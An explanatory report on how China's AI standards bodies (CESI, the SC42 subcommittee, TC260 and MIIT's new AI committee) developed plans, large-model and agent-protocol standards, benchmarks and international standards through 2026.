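The meeting also raised the question of how far AI standards should address social matters. JTC 1 indicated it would ask ISO's management to let SC 42 cover topics such as algorithmic bias. Ding and colleagues expected serious disagreements over this, since countries might differ on what counts as bias even if they could agree on a data format.

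### A committee and an official plan in 2020

The coordinating group could draw up plans and resolve overlaps, but China still lacked a dedicated committee to draft and review AI standards. SAC approved one, the AI subcommittee TC28/SC42, on 18 March 2020. According to CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), the subcommittee's remit covers the foundations of AI, technologies, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications. It is the Chinese counterpart of the international SC 42. SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) confirms that CESI holds the secretariat.

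The subcommittee held its first conference in Beijing on 6 August 2020. CESI hosted it with iFlytek and Tencent's Youtu laboratory, according to China Policy's *new AI standards committee emphasises global collaboration*. EqualOcean reported that the subcommittee had 48 members. Both outlets named the wrong parent committee. China Policy placed the subcommittee under TC260, and EqualOcean placed it under a committee for educational technology. China Policy's mistake matters more, because the internet regulator exerts its influence over standards through TC260.

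The official plan, the Standardization Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), appeared in the same week. The administration shared responsibility for it with four other government bodies: the Cyberspace Administration of China, MIIT, the science ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning. They completed the text on 27 July, printed it on 4 August and put it online on 9 August.

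The guidelines divided AI standards into eight parts instead of the six in CESI's white paper, but most of the structure was the same. They split the white paper's platform section into supporting technologies and basic software and hardware, and also split the key technologies section in two. CESI was not one of the issuing bodies, but it very likely did much of the preparation, given this similarity and the fact that it ran the secretariat of the coordinating group responsible for drafting such plans.

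Security and ethics received more attention than in 2018. The guidelines called for standards on the security of data, algorithms and models, on supply chain management, and on specific products such as smart door locks. Ethics standards were to focus on medicine, transport and emergency rescue. The Cyberspace Administration was one of the issuers, which meant that CESI would have to share this area. In its 2025 report, CESI assigned trustworthiness and management to TC28, and generative AI security to TC260.

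The new targets were less ambitious than the State Council's 2017 wording might suggest. Officials were to settle the overall design and complete preliminary research on more than 20 important standards by 2021, then establish an initial system of AI standards by 2023. The State Council had asked for initial standards by 2020, not a complete system, and China had published some AI standards even before 2017. But three years after the plan, much of the work still consisted of deciding what to write.

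### Did China's state-led approach crowd out civil society?

Ding and colleagues argued in 2018 that Chinese domestic standards can act like regulation. Even a voluntary standard often fills in the details of a law and gives officials requirements they can use to audit a company. China's standard for personal information security, which aimed to give users more control over their data, is the sort of document they had in mind. The argument is persuasive where an authority has a related law to enforce, but it applies less well to many of the standards the white paper listed as urgent, such as a vocabulary for computer vision or a comfort test for virtual reality headsets.

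The other argument was about international work. Ding and colleagues warned that if Chinese officials and experts gained influence over AI standards, policy might tilt towards government-driven technical organisations and weaken the voices of independent civil society. They noted that the white paper's contributors included no major civil society groups like the Partnership on AI or the AI Now Institute, which led similar debates in the United States.

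The voting rules make it hard for any one country to do this alone. Each participating country has one vote in the international SC 42, whatever its size or number of experts. A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and it fails if more than a quarter of all votes are negative. In July 2025 the committee had 48 voting members and 24 observers. If only those 48 voted, and none abstained, a draft would need at least 32 votes in favour, and 13 against would stop it. In that case, China would need 12 allies to block a draft and many more to pass one that others disliked.

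Votes come late in the process, though. The people who propose a standard and write its first draft have already decided much of what the vote will be about. The record of who led the work is therefore a better test, and CESI supplied one in its July 2025 report:

| | Standards led, out of 81 | Registered experts | Leading posts listed by CESI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 31 | More than 300 | Conveners of the trustworthiness group and a joint group on language processing |
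| China | 9 | More than 100 | Convener of Working Group 5, on computational methods |
| United States | 8 | More than 400 | Chair and committee manager |

China led 11 percent of the standards, slightly more than the United States and far less than the European Union. The European figure combines several countries, each with its own vote. Three of the nine standards counted for China were still in development. China's modest share is more believable because CESI had no obvious reason to understate it.

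The posts matter at least as much as the totals. CESI's experts were both convener and secretary of Working Group 5, which has almost the same subject as the study group that Liu Yuli convened in 2018. Liu's early appointment probably helped CESI keep its place in the committee. But a European convened the trustworthiness group, where questions about transparency, risk and bias are most likely to arise. Ding and colleagues had worried most about this area.

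By the end of 2025, China's position was somewhat stronger, and it had begun to lead some work on safety, though it did not dominate it. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) says that Chinese experts also convened Working Group 2, on data, and lists six published standards and five in development under Chinese leadership. Most are technical, such as an overview of computing devices for machine learning and a method for assessing how well a program classifies data. Two are closer to governance: a published specification on the controllability of automated AI systems and unfinished guidance on the risks of generative AI.

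Civil society groups were absent for other reasons besides Chinese influence. Cihon (2019), in *Standards for AI Governance*, found that leading AI research organisations concerned about the technology's risks were "conspicuously absent" from standards work in general. The Partnership on AI was committed to developing best practices, not formal standards. Cihon urged it and similar organisations to become liaisons to standards committees, which can contribute to drafts but cannot vote. Most of these groups were in North America or Europe and could have sought this role regardless of what CESI did. Their absence left more of the drafting to companies and national institutes.

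The warning applies better to China's domestic process. CESI brought in companies, universities and state research institutes to contribute to the white paper, but no listed contributor was there mainly to represent consumers, workers or the people face recognition cameras would film.

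## CESI's AI work since 2021 and its competitor inside the ministry

CESI published a second white paper on AI standardization in July 2021, with 57 contributing organisations, up from 30 in 2018. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper (2021 Edition)* (2021) lists Microsoft's Chinese subsidiary, the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, and CAICT among the contributors, but again no group that mainly represents consumers or workers. The national coordinating group and the Chinese AI subcommittee, whose secretariats CESI ran, replaced SAC and MIIT as the guiding bodies.

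### From speech and vision to large models

The 2021 paper dealt mostly with the AI technologies of its time, such as image recognition, speech software and the chips that ran them. CESI complained that AI chips for different uses had incompatible instruction sets and that smart devices could not connect because their protocols differed. The paper had no section on large models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots.

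In 2024, MIIT issued the *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* with SAC and two other government bodies. The guidelines gave large models their own category and also added categories for agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and embodied AI, which controls robots and other machines. They renamed the "security and ethics" heading "safety and governance" and added a part on AI in manufacturing.

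The targets were also firmer than in 2020, when officials had promised preliminary research on more than 20 important standards. Now they wanted more than 50 new national and sector standards by 2026, with over 1,000 companies helping to promote and apply them. Sector standards counted towards the target, so MIIT could meet part of it with standards it approves itself.

CESI then looked for projects and, by its own account, had collected 187 requests for AI standards by January 2025. In March it brought together 12 technical committees and 13 large state-owned companies to discuss what their industries needed and what they had learned from using DeepSeek's models.

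### The large model series

The main result so far is GB/T 45288, a series of voluntary national standards on large models. Its first three parts, all from 2025, cover general requirements, test methods and the maturity of a provider's service. These match three of the four kinds of large model standard in the 2024 guidelines, which also included the evaluation of generated content.

Part 2 is the most useful to a buyer. SAMR's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), which took effect on 28 February 2025, sets out measures of how well a model understands and generates material and describes how to test for them. Two companies selling chatbots can therefore report results from the same kinds of test.

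In July 2025 CESI listed four further parts, on computer vision, multimodal models (which combine text with images or sound), computer code and speech. The series was evidently a priority in 2026. Yicai's *2025年至今我国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (2026) reported in June that China had issued more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025, and cited the large model series as its example of work on key technologies. It is unclear how many of the four later parts SAC has issued.

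CESI's list also included a planned guidance document on evaluating the alignment of large language models. In AI research, alignment usually means that a system behaves in line with people's intentions and values. CESI probably uses the word more broadly. In its test system, it puts "value alignment" in the security section, next to legality and compliance, and cites China's rules on generative AI as the policy background. A Chinese alignment test may therefore measure compliance with content law as well as whether a model does what its users want.

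The project was under way by July 2025. If the usual 18 months apply, the committee has until about January 2027 at the latest, unless it gets an extension. No final text seems to be public.

### LMBench and the whitelist

CESI also runs its own test system for large models, called LMBench. It has three sections:

- The general section tests language models and multimodal models.
- The industry section has separate tests for fields such as finance, education, steel and electricity.
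- The security section covers legality, value alignment and privacy.

Testers combine objective questions, comparisons between models, human scoring and expert review.

By July 2025, CESI had assessed language models from ten organisations, including Alibaba, Inspur, Baidu, Zhipu and China Mobile, and had drawn up a whitelist of general models. It was also helping state-owned companies such as Sinopec, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid choose a base model, the general system that a company adapts to its own work. CESI's report gives no scores or pass mark, so readers cannot judge how selective the whitelist was.

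The whitelist could matter more than the voluntary standard behind it. If a purchase goes badly, a manager at an electricity company who picked a listed model can point to an assessment by the ministry's own institute. Developers not on the list have a harder time selling their models.

CESI was meanwhile drafting a national guide to selecting and applying large models. The draft sensibly advises buyers to define the task first, test the largest model to see what is possible, and then weigh performance against cost. It recommends that small firms rent access to a model and says that banks and hospitals may need to install one on their own premises. CESI was now writing standards for large models, testing the products and advising customers on how to choose them, so the conflict of interest in its older certification business extended to AI.

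CESI planned to build a broader benchmark system called "Qiusuo". No LMBench results from 2026 appear to be public, so it is unclear whether the whitelist has kept up with newer models.

### Agents and robots

CESI moved fastest on agents. In July 2025 it compared two American protocols. Anthropic's MCP connects an agent to tools and data, and Google's A2A lets agents from different makers work together. CESI wanted a Chinese system that would keep the industry "safe and controllable" and eventually lead the field. It had similar reasons for its hardware work. TC28 was writing compatibility standards to weaken what CESI called the monopoly of Nvidia chips combined with the American software frameworks TensorFlow and PyTorch.

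CESI and more than 80 other organisations launched a joint initiative on agent protocols at the 2025 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. SAC had issued the resulting series, GB/Z 185, by early June 2026. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) credits CESI with leading the work, alongside Huawei, Tsinghua University and about 30 others. It counts eight documents, while Zhao's report for the state news agency Xinhua, *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列7项国家标准发布* (2026), counts seven. Both list the same seven topics: overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, description, discovery, interaction and the use of tools.

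Under this scheme, a travel agent program booking a hotel room would have an identity code and credentials. It would search for a booking agent and read a standard description of what that agent can do. The two would exchange messages in an agreed format, and the booking agent would use the hotel's reservation software. If the booking went wrong, the identity records would help show which agent had acted.

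MIIT expects the series to lower the cost of connecting systems. CESI's vice president Fan Kefeng said the series sets basic principles and minimum capabilities for the industry, which is a rather strong claim for GB/Z documents, since they are only guidance. Wang Zhiqin, a vice president of CAICT, was more cautious in July 2026, saying the technology, standards and business models for networks of agents were all still exploratory.

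Companies nevertheless have reasons to adopt the series. In May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and MIIT jointly called for the country to implement agent interconnection standards, and pilot users had already signed up. The mandatory agent security standard that SAC ordered in 2026 is a separate project, and only that standard could keep a product off the market.

CESI's work on embodied AI is less advanced. In 2025 it had four guidance projects, on robot systems, training data, large models for robots, and a five-level scale of robot intelligence. Robot makers such as UBTECH and AgiBot took part. By early 2026 CESI had led 12 national and sector standards in the field and released a robot test, EIbench 1.0, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*. In July 2026 embodied AI was still part of SAMR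 and MIIT's programme of 146 national AI standard projects.

### Who writes the safety standards

Two national committees share the work on AI safety, and TC260 does more of it than TC28. TC260 handles the security of generative AI and the labelling of AI-made content. In 2025 CESI listed 21 national standards and projects on safety and governance, and 14 of them have titles beginning with "Cybersecurity Technology", the label TC260 uses.

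TC28's projects include general rules for trustworthy AI and a way to assess how well an organisation manages AI risk. The subjects on the cybersecurity list relate more directly to AI products, and include training data, guardrails that block harmful outputs, security requirements for agents and robots, and guidance on AI applications involving minors.

The best-known of the cybersecurity standards is GB/T 45654, on the basic security of generative AI services. SAC issued the final text on 25 April 2025, and it took effect that November. It has requirements for the training data, the model and the provider's security measures. The appendix on how to assess a service is longer than the requirements, which makes the standard unusually easy to use as a checklist.

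CSET, the Georgetown centre that also translated CESI's white papers, notes in its translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* that the final version is more detailed than an earlier draft. For example, developers should have procedures to keep personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless they have explicit permission. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter measures when its AI companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

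CESI hosts the secretariat of TC260, as SESEC confirms, and that of TC609, the national committee for data standards. CESI's staff therefore organise the daily work on both sides of the safety programme. They can spot drafts that contradict each other, and they learn early what the internet regulator wants.

CESI runs TC260's secretariat, but as in TC28, this does not give it control over the outcome. TC260 takes its guidance from the Cyberspace Administration, and MIIT's ownership of CESI does not give the ministry authority over the committee. The Cyberspace Administration also registers generative AI models and had registered 401 by June 2025. A company having trouble with its registration has to satisfy that regulator, and CESI cannot grant it an exception.

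### A second AI committee

MIIT has much more freedom with sector standards, and in December 2024 it set up its own committee, MIIT/TC1, to write them for AI. TechNode reported that the committee had 41 members, including people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the robot maker Unitree. It covers model evaluation, datasets, software platforms, large language models and AI risk management, and CESI was already working on all of these subjects. The committee first met on 27 December. According to Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee*, it was the ministry's first standardization committee of its own.

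CAICT almost certainly runs the committee's secretariat. A World Internet Conference standards plan from November 2025 lists the committee's secretary-general, Wei Kai, under CAICT. CAICT's AI institute has also organised tests that build on one of the committee's standards. CESI is a vice-chair unit, which gives it a senior seat but not the daily management that makes a secretariat valuable. This is unusual for CESI, though other organisations have long been in the same position in committees that CESI runs.

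SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports that the new committee attracted more than 800 member organisations and formed eight working groups within a year. The 41 people of 2024 are the committee itself, while the 800 organisations probably take part mostly through the working groups. By 30 December 2025, 88 standards had passed working group review. That is an early stage, and Wei listed others as still awaiting approval, so 88 is not the number published.

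In August 2026, MIIT approved a CAICT-led series of standards on platforms for large models. The series covers processing data, training models, running trained models and managing computing resources. Four of the standards took effect on 1 November.

### Rivals or partners?

SESEC first suggested in its account of the December 2025 meeting that MIIT/TC1 and the Chinese AI subcommittee might come to compete. A few months later it wrote as if the competition already existed, and speculated that a new robotics committee would complicate it further. SESEC offered little direct evidence of a dispute, but the two committees do cover much of the same ground:

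| | Chinese AI subcommittee | MIIT/TC1 |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | March 2020 | December 2024 |
| Secretariat | CESI | Almost certainly CAICT |
| Main product | National standards | Sector standards |
| Final approval | SAC | MIIT |
| International route | ISO and the IEC | At least one project in the International Telecommunication Union |
| Related robot test | CESI's EIbench 1.0 | CAICT's EAI Bench |

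The overlap is clearest in the last row. CAICT's first round of robot testing covered nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body, and six companies completed it. A robot maker that wants an official-looking result can now go to either institute, and few small companies will want to prepare for both tests. Each institute benefits if buyers start asking for its method.

The law supports a division of labour by barring sector standards from duplicating voluntary national ones. The same rules keep general technical requirements for ordinary products and services out of sector standards, as the communications association CCSA (2024) explained to its members. A national standard can therefore set out how to judge a large model while a sector standard covers the platform that trains it, which is roughly how GB/T 45288 and CAICT's August series fit together. Sector standards may also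 be quicker to produce, which would let the ministry try out a requirement in industry before anyone proposes it nationally.

MIIT also has a strong position in both committees' work. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists Xiong Jijun of MIIT as chairman of TC28, the parent of the Chinese AI subcommittee, and three officials from MIIT departments as vice chairmen. Liu Xiangang, CESI's president, is secretary-general. If the two institutes draft the same standard, the ministry's officials are in a position to stop one of them.

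MIIT may already be trying to balance CESI and CAICT. In December 2025 it created the robotics committee, MIIT/TC08, and gave the secretariat to a third body, the Chinese Institute of Electronics. One person from CESI and one from CAICT became deputy secretaries-general. CESI promised to coordinate its standards and benchmarks with the new committee.

The legal rules prevent duplicate standards better than duplicate tests, because they govern what a ministry may publish but not which benchmarks its institutes offer. The institutes are therefore most likely to compete over testing, and for the attention of the companies whose engineers do much of the drafting, since both committees want experts from the same few firms.

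### The totals for 2026

Xin Guobin, a vice minister of MIIT, said at a press conference on 26 August 2026 that China had formulated nearly 200 key standards for the AI sector (Xinhua, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector*, 2026). This total covers the whole country, not just CESI. Xin did not say how many were national or sector standards, which committees wrote them, or what made a standard "key".

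SAMR announced on 24 November that China has led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 29 are foundational, on subjects such as data governance and security. The other 49, which 15 technical bodies worked on, apply AI to sectors such as smart cities and manufacturing. Some of the 78 are projects that have only just begun. SAMR is also having 78 Chinese national standards translated into 12 languages, but that is a separate count.

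The figure of 78 covers many committees besides the international SC 42, so it does not mean that China's share of SC 42 has jumped since July 2025, when CESI counted nine Chinese-led standards there. The 78 probably leaves out most of China's work in the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. CESI counted 100 standards on AI in multimedia there in 2025, 96 of them led by China. SAMR's Chinese-language briefing placed the 29 foundational standards in ISO and the IEC.

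CESI's own role is clearer in individual projects. People's Daily Overseas Edition's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026) quotes CESI expert Fan Kefeng on a Chinese-led standard for managing data quality in machine learning. Fan said that EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing compliance with AI rules, but did not name the bodies. Jia Yijun, another CESI expert, described the international guidance on generative AI risks, which Chinese companies can use to develop and test models or review content.

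China has also proposed an international standard on the security of large models in use. It covers leaks of one customer's data to another and attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material a model reads. The proposal still needs support from other countries.
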